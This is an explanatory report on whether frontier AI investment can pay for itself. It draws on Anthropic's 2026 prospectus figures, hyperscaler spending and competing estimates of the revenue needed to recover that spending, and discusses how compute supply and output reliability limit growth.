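# Whether frontier AI investment can pay for itself, and how computing capacity and reliability limit progress

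## What is being bought and who pays for it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and the work of building and running them. That work requires enormous computing power ("compute"), which in turn requires specialized chips, large buildings and a great deal of electricity. A few companies are buying all of these on a scale with few precedents. The five largest buyers are on course to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, several times what the best-known AI developers earn from selling their models.

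Analysts disagree about whether investors in frontier AI will recover their money. Some think revenue will arrive only after the chips have lost their value, while others think it is growing fast enough to catch up with spending. A third view is that AI will prove as valuable as its builders hope but investors will lose money anyway, because competition will lead to customers getting the gains. All three views concern the same flows of money, so it helps to know who pays whom.

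### From the customer to the chip maker

An AI laboratory is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains frontier models. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus (called an S-1 in the United States) to sell shares to the public. Readers can use its accounts to trace in some detail where customers' money goes.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that roughly 80% of it came from businesses that pay based on usage. Over the same six months, the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is about 55 cents for each dollar of revenue.

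Much of that money goes to hyperscalers, companies that own very large data centers and use or rent out their computing power. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. A hyperscaler pays for electricity and staff out of the rent, and the rest has to cover the buildings and the chips. It buys many of the chips from suppliers such as Nvidia. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft also design their own, which lets them keep profit that would otherwise go to a supplier (S&P Global, *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly*, 2026).

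Sometimes a separate company owns the computing equipment. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes one that borrows from investors, buys racks of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. The investors committed $34.5 billion for a little over one gigawatt of equipment.

The order of these payments matters more than the number of parties involved. The chip maker gets its money first, when the data center is built, while the revenue from customers comes last, over several years, and may not come at all.

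### Counting the same sale twice

Adding up the AI revenue of every company in the chain gives too large a total because it counts some money more than once. When a customer pays Anthropic a dollar, Anthropic reports it as revenue, and its suppliers then report the 55 cents that Anthropic spends on compute as their own revenue. One dollar of spending by an AI user therefore produces $1.55 of reported revenue, before counting chip makers' sales.

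Anthropic and OpenAI account for sales through cloud partners differently. When a customer buys $100 of AI service through a hyperscaler's cloud, Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and lists the partner's cut as an expense, while OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026). Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts OpenAI's share at about 20 cents on the dollar. Both treatments are legitimate, and the choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product.

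A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that booking only the net amount would lower its revenue by 6 to 10%, which would still leave it roughly $20 billion a year ahead of OpenAI.

Investment can also be circular. Amazon and Google are both Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest commercial counterparties, according to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026). If Google buys Anthropic shares and Anthropic spends the proceeds on Google's cloud, Google reports cloud revenue that began as its own money. This isn't improper, but such revenue is poor evidence of demand. In Anthropic's case, the circular flow looks small so far. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, which suggests that customers have covered most of its bills.

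### Revenue, margin and the uses of compute

AI laboratories often quote annualized revenue, which scales recent revenue, usually one month's, up to a full year. In September 2026 the figures were more than $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, levels both companies expected to pass during the year. Booked revenue is much lower. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the amended prospectus that Anthropic took in $16.956 billion in the third quarter. Adding the first half brings the nine-month total to $33.2 billion. Both measures are accurate, but they differ widely because Anthropic has grown so fast, from sales of only $4.7 billion in the first quarter. Comparing annualized revenue with a calendar year of spending therefore makes revenue look too high relative to spending.

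Margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting costs. Gross margin subtracts only the cost of delivering the product. Kahn gives that cost as $2.4 billion for Anthropic's first half, which implies a gross margin of about 85%. Operating margin also subtracts research, sales and administration. Anthropic's operating margin was 8% in the second quarter and -3% in the third. The company attributed the drop mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Based on figures from Sacra, a company that researches private firms, compute costs equaled 58% of revenue that quarter.

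The two margins differ largely because of what laboratories do with compute. They use it to produce models (training), to run finished models for users (inference), and to carry out research experiments and trial runs, many of which lead nowhere. Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half went on serving customers. Most of it went on research and development, which includes both training and experiments.

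Inference costs rise and fall with sales, so a laboratory can recover them as it goes. The return on training and research spending depends on the next model. A laboratory could in principle stop that spending and keep earning its gross margin, but probably not for long. *Anthropic's S-1 in charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old.

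### What one campus costs

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, works out what a typical site costs in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). His example is a campus for training AI that draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 American households use. Cooling and other overheads take a sixth of the power. The remaining 167 megawatts can run about 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 system, each with 72 chips, or about 84,000 chips in all.

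He estimates the total cost at $8.2 billion. The building and its fittings cost $2.2 billion, and extra power infrastructure such as substations costs $0.4 billion. The other $5.6 billion, about two-thirds of the total, is for IT equipment, mostly the servers that hold the AI chips, plus networking and storage. Five such campuses add up to a gigawatt, which gives his figure of about $41 billion per gigawatt.

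In an earlier draft, from March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh showed the arithmetic behind this estimate. The facility costs $11 million per megawatt, and he assumed that 70% of the capacity holds AI hardware at $40 million per megawatt. The result depends heavily on that 70%. The same method gives $33 billion per gigawatt at 50% and $53 billion at 100%. S&P Global cites a lower range of $25 billion to $30 billion, but that is for a data center built for inference and uses estimates from September 2025 that leave out some custom chips. As a rough check, the loan for Anthropic's TPU racks suggests that Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is at least in the right range. The lenders put up $34.5 billion for slightly more than a gigawatt, and his equipment cost is about $34 billion per gigawatt of power that reaches the racks.

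Money spent on lasting assets like these is capital expenditure. Companies spread this cost over the years they expect to use the assets, subtracting each year's loss of value, called depreciation, from profit. Alphabet assumes six years for servers and networking equipment and seven to 40 for data centers, according to its finance chief, quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Over six years, the campus's $5.6 billion of equipment costs $933 million a year. If the building and power gear last 20 years, they add $130 million a year. The owner therefore spends $8.2 billion at the start but reports an expense of only about $1.1 billion a year. If the equipment actually lasts three years, the annual expense is nearly $2 billion.

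A hyperscaler can report healthy profits while spending more cash than it takes in. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, is therefore a more useful measure here than profit. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

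### The total so far

The five main hyperscalers spent about $97 billion on capital expenditure in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. For 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh gives a projection of more than $800 billion, which would exceed the cash from the companies' operations for the first time. Until now, most of the money for AI data centers could come from older businesses such as search advertising, online retail and office software. AI customers were not paying for the buildout and did not need to. The companies are now turning increasingly to leases and borrowed money.

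The companies' own forecasts point the same way. Fitzgerald tracks the guidance of four of them, without Oracle:

| Company | Guidance for 2026, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

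The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before. Microsoft's October figure is $5 billion below its July figure because other companies delivered capacity late, so the drop doesn't suggest that Microsoft is reconsidering its spending. The companies have given no totals for 2027, but they speak of spending "meaningfully more", and Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of a trillion dollars is likely.

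These totals are an imperfect measure of AI spending. They include things that have little to do with AI. For example, only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter went to its cloud business. The totals can also miss data centers and chips that outside investors own and the hyperscalers or laboratories rent.

Van Nieuwerburgh has also estimated the cost of the whole American buildout. His September paper put it at $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, compared with the 2.4% he gives for the railroads between 1865 and 1890. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) reported that by October he had lowered the total to nearly $9 trillion, and that the buildout would eventually need $3.55 trillion of revenue a year to earn a 10% return. A revision of more than a trillion dollars in a few weeks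 suggests that such projections are uncertain.

### Two constraints

A laboratory that runs short of compute must turn customers away, train a smaller model or run fewer experiments. It cannot add capacity quickly, because a new site may wait years for a grid connection. Supply is tight enough to raise prices. Anthropic told investors that the compute it rented at short notice in the third quarter "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, but the company still took $5.0 billion of it. The hyperscalers, which sell compute, also report a shortage. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

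Reliability, meaning how consistently a system does a task correctly, including on repeated tries and under small changes to the task, limits what its output is worth. The time or money spent catching errors is the verification cost. For illustration, suppose an employee does a job for $100 and an AI can do it instead. If the AI never fails, the customer might pay up to $100 for it. But if checking each result costs $60, and the employee has to redo the one job in five that the AI gets wrong, checking and redoing work costs an average of $80 per job. The most a sensible customer will pay for the AI then falls to $20.

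Some customers complain that they get too little for their money. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that the consultancy Bain had surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. Errors alone probably don't explain that. Companies also kept buying despite the disappointment, since Anthropic's revenue in the following quarter was 47% higher than in the one before.

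Computing capacity and reliability both affect the same cycle. AI companies buy compute with their revenue and additional money from investors, then use it to build better models, which bring in more revenue. The price they can charge depends partly on how far customers can trust the output. This cycle can also slow down. Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, a slowdown that Nolan (2026) also noted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Mowshowitz attributes it mostly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', though he mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months. One quarter of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

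A slower loop is a problem mainly because the bills are fixed. Rijo reported that by the start of November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic owes much of this whether or not anyone uses the capacity, but many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

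## The case that revenue will arrive too late

People who hold this view mostly accept that AI is useful and that its sales are growing fast, but they object to the timing. Chips lose value every year whether or not there is demand for them, so revenue in 2032 does little to pay for chips bought in 2026. In *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026), written with Jared Bernstein, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, the economist Ryan Cummings expects AI to produce trillions of dollars of profit eventually, "just not in this super-accelerated timeline that is required to justify the investments". Mark Zandi of Moody's made the related argument at the end of November that revenue cannot keep paying for both infrastructure and shareholder returns, as reported in *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist* (Pringle, 2026).

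Whether they are right depends on how much revenue the builders need, and by when. Published estimates range from $650 billion a year to $6 trillion.

### Cahn's arithmetic

The best-known estimate comes from the venture capitalist David Cahn, who has updated it about once a year since 2023. Cahn (2026), in *AI’s $1.5T Question*, starts by multiplying Nvidia's projected fourth-quarter data center sales by four. His result implies annual sales of about $375 billion. That looks plausible, since Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, report data center sales of $75.2 billion for the quarter that ended in April, or about $300 billion a year.

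Chips are only part of a data center's cost, so Cahn doubles the $375 billion to get a total of $750 billion. He doubles it again because the hyperscaler and the company selling the AI product together keep a 50% margin. Only $50 of every $100 a customer pays is left to cover the data center, so $750 billion of data centers requires $1.5 trillion in sales.

The same method gave $200 billion in September 2023, $600 billion in June 2024 and $840 billion in June 2025. All four figures add up to roughly $3 trillion, which Cahn treats as the total requirement since ChatGPT appeared.

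The $1.5 trillion is the revenue that one year's purchases must bring in over their whole working life, not a yearly target. If the equipment lasts five years, the 2026 purchases must bring in about $300 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualized revenue of about $105 billion in September. Companies will also buy equipment in 2027 and 2028. If they kept spending $750 billion every year, five years' worth of purchases would eventually be in use at once, and together they would have to bring in $1.5 trillion a year.

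Both doublings are rough, but a more detailed model from Goldman Sachs helps to check them. Zhang (2026), in the Chinese-language article *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*, reports that Goldman puts the full cost of AI capacity at about $42 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia says it earns about $25 billion per gigawatt from its Blackwell systems. That suggests multiplying Nvidia's sales by 1.7 instead of two. But starting from Nvidia's sales leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design. Cahn expects his chip-based method to give estimates that are increasingly too low for this reason, and because memory has become so expensive. His second method avoids the problem by doubling the forecasts of hyperscalers' data center spending in 2026, which are around $750 billion, and it gives the same answer.

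The 50% margin is more doubtful, and may be too generous to the industry. After paying for compute, Anthropic alone kept about 45 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, which leaves five cents of Cahn's margin for the hyperscaler's electricity, staff and profit. According to *高盛测算* (Zhao, 2026), another Chinese-language account of the Goldman model, depreciation would take about 58% of a hyperscaler's AI revenue if the company earned Goldman's target return. At that rate, only 32 cents of the customer's dollar would cover depreciation, and the revenue required for 2026 would rise from $1.5 trillion to about $2.3 trillion. This applies only to sales through a separate laboratory, because Google has no second company to pay when it sells access to its own models.

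Despite his discouraging numbers, Cahn writes that AI coding has made the route to revenue clearer than it was in 2023, and that "we should all stand in awe" of Anthropic's growth.

### What a delay costs

Cahn's method counts a dollar of revenue the same in 2027 as in 2031, although an investor paid in 2027 could earn a return on it by 2031. Discounting corrects for this. If investors can earn 10% a year, $100 today will grow to $161 in five years, so a promise of $161 in five years is worth only $100 now. In general, cash that arrives in *t* years is worth its amount divided by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors require. A discounted cash flow model adds up these values for every year, plus the discounted value of the asset at the end, which may be close to nothing for an old AI chip.

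A company that spends $100 million on servers that last five years needs $20 million a year after running costs to get its money back, and $26.4 million a year to earn a 10% return. If customers are slow to arrive and the servers earn nothing for the first two years, each of the remaining three years must bring in $48.7 million to earn the same 10%, which is 84% more. For a building that lasts 20 years, the same delay raises the yearly requirement by only about 26%. Delay raises the required revenue most for short-lived assets, which is why so much of this dispute is about how long chips stay useful.

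Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, calculate the revenue that six large firms would need to break even on their past and planned AI spending. They discount at the firms' weighted average cost of capital, the blended return that shareholders and lenders require. Since 2024, the six firms have spent $1.2 trillion and earned $277 billion in AI revenue. They calculate that the firms need $520 billion to $850 billion in revenue next year and, if planned spending goes ahead, $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion over ten years, an average of $1.3 trillion to $1.9 trillion a year.

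Most of the ten-year figure is for data centers that don't exist yet. If revenue disappoints in 2027, the firms can cancel some of the later spending, which would lower the requirement. They can't cancel the $1.2 trillion they have already spent or whatever they have signed binding contracts for.

### AI revenue inside large firms

The $277 billion is hard to check because large technology companies don't report AI revenue consistently, and Microsoft doesn't publish a figure. Bernstein and Cummings themselves used a wider count in October, when they put the revenue needed by 2030 at five to six times what firms earn now "under the most general possible assumptions". That implies current revenue of $400 billion to $600 billion a year. S&P Global puts "AI-exposed" revenue at 58 companies much higher, at $1.354 trillion in 2026, but a total that includes chip makers' sales counts the same money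 more than once.

A harder problem is that some of the benefit never appears as AI revenue. Meta is the clearest case, because it earns its money mainly from advertising, yet Goldman expects it to spend $309 billion on AI capacity in 2026 and 2027. If better models help Meta choose ads that people click on, the gain shows up as advertising revenue. Google could make similar gains in search and on YouTube. When a company's engineers use AI to write software faster, the gain shows up as lower costs rather than revenue.

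Leaving out this revenue would understate the return on AI, but counting all growth in advertising would greatly overstate it, because advertising was growing anyway. Meta can run experiments to measure how much of the growth comes from AI, while outsiders see only the total. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a paper hosted by Vanderbilt University, calls extra revenue from adding AI to existing products "far from certain".

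Goldman's spending forecasts put a rough limit on how much this matters, though. Goldman expects six companies to spend $1.73 trillion in 2026 and 2027, with Meta accounting for 18% and Alphabet for 27%. If all of Meta's spending and half of Alphabet's paid for itself through advertising and internal use, the other customers would have to cover 31% less. That is a large correction, but the firms would still fall well short on Bernstein and Cummings's numbers.

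### How the estimates compare

In July, an analysis by Callum Williams of *The Economist* concluded that AI revenues were growing fast but not fast enough. Williams has also compared several estimates of added annual revenue by 2030. Bernstein and Cummings report that these estimates are close, ranging from $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion.

nabtrade (2026), an Australian share-trading service, reached $2.7 trillion with assumptions that anyone can check. It supposes that companies invest $5.3 trillion in assets that last eight years and want a 12% return. The discounting formula then gives a little over $1 trillion a year of cash after running costs. If 40% of revenue is left as cash, revenue has to be about $2.7 trillion. That is well above the $1.7 trillion or so that nabtrade gives for the whole global pharmaceutical industry.

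The analysts' agreement shows that they made no arithmetic mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that their inputs are right. Although they worked separately, they applied a standard finance method to similar spending forecasts. Cahn's rougher calculation also gives a similar result. Goldman expects the six companies to spend an average of $1.38 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030, and doubling that gives $2.8 trillion.

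Goldman's own estimate looks much lower, at $1.42 trillion from 2028 to 2030, or about $474 billion a year. It covers only the six companies' spending in 2026 and 2027, and it counts the money hyperscalers need to receive, before laboratories add their own costs. Goldman also applies its 15% target return to the average annual spending of $863 billion instead of the full $1.73 trillion. Some reduction in the base is fair because assets lose book value as they age, but applying 15% to the full amount would raise the total to about $1.9 trillion.

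In Goldman's model, the companies would need about $920 billion in revenue over the three years to cover depreciation and running costs, for a return of zero. The "required revenue" of $1.42 trillion is the target for a decent return. If revenue fell between the two, the companies would still make some money, but less than they wanted.

The consultancy Bain estimated in *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) that the industry would need $2 trillion a year by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short. That shortfall already counts money that Bain thought companies could find by moving their own computing to the cloud and reinvesting savings from AI, so the figure to compare with the $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion is the full $2 trillion.

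A year later, Bain raised the requirement to $6 trillion a year by 2031. According to *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments* (Cooter, 2026), Bain expects annual spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion and assumes that capital expenditure is about 25% of revenue. It thinks existing consumer and business markets could supply up to $1.8 trillion, which leaves $4.2 trillion to come from new ones such as robotics, self-driving vehicles and drug discovery. Bain's summary, *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026), says that boosting productivity won't be enough to justify the investment. The 25% ratio also fits Bain's 2025 forecast of $500 billion in spending and $2 trillion in required revenue, so the requirement tripled because the spending forecast did.

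At the bottom of the range, J.P. Morgan estimated that $650 billion of annual revenue would justify $5 trillion of investment, according to *After the AI Crash*. Even if none of that revenue went to expenses, it would take almost eight years just to recover the $5 trillion. The estimate makes sense if most of the assets keep earning for decades, which is reasonable to expect of buildings and power lines but not of short-lived chips.

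| Estimate | Spending covered | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cahn, July 2026 | About $750 billion, one year's purchases | $1.5 trillion over the equipment's life |
| Goldman Sachs, September 2026 | $1.73 trillion, 2026–27 | $1.42 trillion over 2028–30, received by hyperscalers |
| J.P. Morgan | $5 trillion over five years | $650 billion a year |
| Bain, September 2025 | $500 billion a year by 2030 | $2 trillion a year |
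| nabtrade, August 2026 | $5.3 trillion in total | $2.7 trillion a year |
| Bain, September 2026 | $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 | $6 trillion a year |

### The assumption that moves the answer most

Since nabtrade states all its inputs, one can change them one at a time and recalculate:

| Change to nabtrade's assumptions | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| None | $2.7 trillion |
| Required return of 8% instead of 12% | $2.3 trillion |
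| Required return of 15% | $3.0 trillion |
| Assets last five years instead of eight | $3.7 trillion |
| 50% of revenue left as cash instead of 40% | $2.1 trillion |
| 25% of revenue left as cash | $4.3 trillion |

In these models, the margin has the largest effect on the revenue needed. The margin is the share of each customer's dollar that is left to pay for the data center and give its owner a return, and halving it doubles the revenue needed. Asset life matters less, and the discount rate matters least. Raising the discount rate from 8% to 15% adds less than a third to the revenue needed.

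This also explains most of the difference between Bain's estimate and the others. If capital expenditure settled at 50% of revenue instead of 25%, Bain's required revenue would fall from $6 trillion to $3 trillion, and its shortfall from $4.2 trillion to $1.2 trillion. Bain's 25% may suit a mature cloud business with many other costs, but it seems low for AI sold through a laboratory like Anthropic. Anthropic spends 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute. In Goldman's model, a hyperscaler would need about four of those cents for electricity, staff and other running costs. That leaves roughly 51 cents for the data center and its owner, which would put nabtrade's revenue requirement at about $2.1 trillion.

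One company's accounts are a weak basis for forecasting the whole industry, and the share of revenue that Anthropic spends on compute could easily change. Competition could force laboratories to cut prices, which would reduce their revenue and raise the share spent on compute. Laboratories may also want to keep more of each dollar once they have public shareholders. Still, $2 trillion a year looks like a more defensible central figure than $6 trillion for spending on the scale nabtrade assumes. That is roughly four times the $400 billion to $600 billion that Bernstein and Cummings's most generous count implies for today.

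### Zitron's claim that demand is thin

All these estimates allow for enough customers to come, but late. Ed Zitron, who has written long and hostile analyses of AI companies' finances, thinks the customers mostly aren't there. He argues in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (2026) that hyperscalers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to bring in tens of billions, and that even this revenue depends increasingly on whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay their bills.

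His best evidence is Microsoft's AI revenue. Citing Bloomberg, he puts it at about $34 billion for the year to June 2026, of which $24.1 billion came from OpenAI. Everyone else paid about $10 billion, in a year when Microsoft's capital expenditure was about $115 billion. He also cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the future revenue that customers have promised to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

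These figures show that hyperscalers depend on very few buyers. They don't settle whether demand is thin, because a laboratory mostly passes on demand from its own customers. That depends on whether the laboratory's money comes from those customers or from investors. Zitron has a point about OpenAI. *After the AI Crash* gives its 2025 revenue as $13 billion, and it paid Microsoft nearly twice that in the 12 months from mid-2025. Its sales grew during those months, but investors very likely paid part of the bill. Anthropic fits his account less well than it did a year ago. In 2025 it lost more than $1.76 for each dollar of revenue, according to Bernstein and Cummings, so investors paid most of its bills. In the second and third quarters of 2026, however, its revenue roughly covered its operating costs, and businesses that pay by usage had supplied most of its sales in the first half of the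 year.

Zitron also denies that AI revenue growth is accelerating dramatically, and in June he published the essay *AI Is Slowing Down* (2026). Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter, but the company still added more than $5 billion of quarterly revenue, so the slowdown does not show an absence of demand.

Evidence from the wider economy gives him more support. In October the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned that many firms were seeing no financial payoff from AI and that companies outside the technology industry were pulling back, as Moore (2026) reported in *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, found more mixed evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they report that adoption is growing rapidly among both consumers and firms, but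 that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. They finished most of their analysis in June, so it misses the second half of the year.

Demand therefore seems narrow at present, with a limited number of customers buying a great deal and most businesses buying little. Zitron expects it to stay that way. Cahn, Bernstein and Cummings's argument doesn't depend on his forecast, because equipment that lasts about five years can lose money even if most of those businesses become heavy users in ten years.

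## The case that revenue will catch up with spending

People who expect AI investment to pay for itself can accept most of the calculations of how much revenue the builders need. They think AI revenue can reach $2 trillion or more a year by 2030, because it has already grown so fast and because the work AI might do is worth far more than that. Some add that building too little is riskier than building too much, and that companies wouldn't spend this much without good reason to expect a return.

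### The growth it would take

Revenue that grows at a yearly rate *g* reaches (1 + *g*)^*n* times its starting level after *n* years. Growing from *A* to *B* in *n* years therefore requires a yearly rate of (*B*/*A*)^(1/*n*) − 1.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as AI revenue today. A narrow count, which includes only the two leading laboratories, is about $131 billion. Anthropic had annualized revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*), and OpenAI had about $50 billion at the end of November (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). A wide count is about $500 billion, the middle of the range that Bernstein and Cummings's most generous definition implies.

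| Revenue needed | Yearly growth from $131 billion | Yearly growth from $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion by the end of 2030 | 98% | 41% |
| $2.7 trillion by the end of 2030 | 113% | 52% |
| $6 trillion by the end of 2031 | 115% | 64% |

The rates in the middle column are too demanding, because Google, Microsoft and many others also sell AI. Those in the right column are probably too lenient, because their loose definition includes some sales that would exist without AI.

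Anthropic has grown much faster than any of these rates. Its annualized revenue was $4 billion in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, so it grew twentyfold in 15 months. The two laboratories together had reached $100 billion by July 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Their rise to $131 billion since then is equivalent to annual growth of about 90% if it took five months, or 125% if it took four. Even this slower pace is close to what the narrow count requires.

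Some much larger businesses are growing at similar rates. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% from a year earlier to $46 billion, and Google's rose 103% to about $31 billion (Parekh, 2026, *‘Pulling Out All the Stops’ in AI*). Their combined growth of 59% is more than the growth needed for 2030 under the wide count, but many of their customers buy no AI, and sales of its own chips raised Google's figure. Part of the growth may also be circular, since both companies sell compute to Anthropic.

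Growth rates usually fall as businesses get bigger, which is a problem for all these calculations. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, which Kahn quotes, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time". If the two laboratories triple their revenue in 2027 and their growth rate then halves every year, to 100%, 50% and 25%, they would reach about $1.5 trillion at the end of 2030. With the same halving, revenue on the wide count would have to double in 2027 to get just past $2 trillion. Google's cloud revenue has just doubled in a year, but Amazon's, which is one and a half times as large, grew far more slowly.

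How quickly growth slows therefore matters more than how fast it is now, but there is little evidence for predicting it. One encouraging sign is that Anthropic isn't relying on a fixed group of buyers to spend ever more. The number of customers paying it at least $100,000 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, about as fast as its quarterly revenue, though some of them were smaller customers whose bills passed the threshold.

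OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of November was roughly the same as two months earlier, and about 20% below the company's internal expectations. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, insiders attributed this to customers not increasing their spending, and a poorly received model was at least partly to blame. Anthropic added about $10 billion of annualized revenue in October alone, so OpenAI's stall looks more like business lost to competitors than a general loss of interest in AI.

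### How earlier forecasts turned out

A forecast made in 2025 that applied the rule about slowing growth too strictly would have been far too low. Todd, a writer on AI who also sits on a forecasting panel, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that nearly everyone had guessed too low. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that level by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid AI progress, projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion by then.

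Todd's own median forecast was that frontier AI revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to add $94 billion in a few weeks to reach that figure by themselves. Todd says revenue is the only subject he may have been too optimistic about.

The forecasts of AI's abilities missed by much more. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Todd expected models to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They had scored 94% by September, more than three years ahead of his forecast. Revenue reached the superforecasters' figure only about five months early. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Better models have brought in more money than most people expected, but revenue has exceeded expectations by far less than ability has, so another leap in ability may not bring an equally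 large rise in revenue.

Skeptics have made mistakes too. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines Zitron's November 2024 claim that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Zitron was wrong about sales, since Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. His doubts about profit look better supported, because operating profit rose only 10% in that half, after rising 48% in 2024.

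These forecasts covered only a year or two, while the narrow count requires revenue to multiply by 15 in four years. Past underestimates of early growth are only weak evidence of when growth will slow.

### What the work is worth

Optimists think AI companies could reach $2 trillion in revenue by competing for the money employers spend on wages. Software budgets are too small to supply that much, since the world spent only about $400 billion on subscription software in 2024.

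*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts American GDP at about $31.5 trillion in 2026. If half of that, roughly $16 trillion, goes to pay, then AI sellers' revenue is $16 trillion times the share of this paid work that AI does, times the price of AI as a fraction of the pay it replaces.

| Share of American paid work AI does | Pay for that work | Revenue if AI costs 10% as much | If 20% | If 50% |
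|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.8 trillion | $0.08 trillion | $0.16 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| 10% | $1.6 trillion | $0.16 trillion | $0.32 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 25% | $4 trillion | $0.4 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $2 trillion |
| 50% | $8 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $4 trillion |

AI would have to do a quarter of American paid work at half the price to bring in $2 trillion. If the rest of the world bought as much as the United States, an eighth of American work would be enough. Companies that use AI themselves also need less revenue than the table suggests. In nabtrade's example, 40 cents of each dollar of sales is left to pay for the data center, so $100 billion of extra cash from Meta's own use of its chips would cover as much of that cost as $250 billion of AI sales.

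Some executives have far larger numbers in mind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter value its output at $52 trillion a year by treating it as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000. SpaceX, the parent of the laboratory xAI, put its AI market at $26.5 trillion in its May prospectus, but $22.7 trillion of that is an estimate of the entire digital economy. Such totals cover everything AI might affect, so they are a poor guide to what anyone will pay for it.

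The weak point in this case is the low price of AI relative to the pay for the work it assists with. According to Todd, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If those tasks made up the same share of American pay, AI was helping with about $0.9 trillion of work. Anthropic's annualized revenue was a little over $9 billion around then, and OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025, so the two companies earned between two and three cents for each dollar of pay. At that price, they would collect less than $400 billion even if AI assisted with every paid task in the country.

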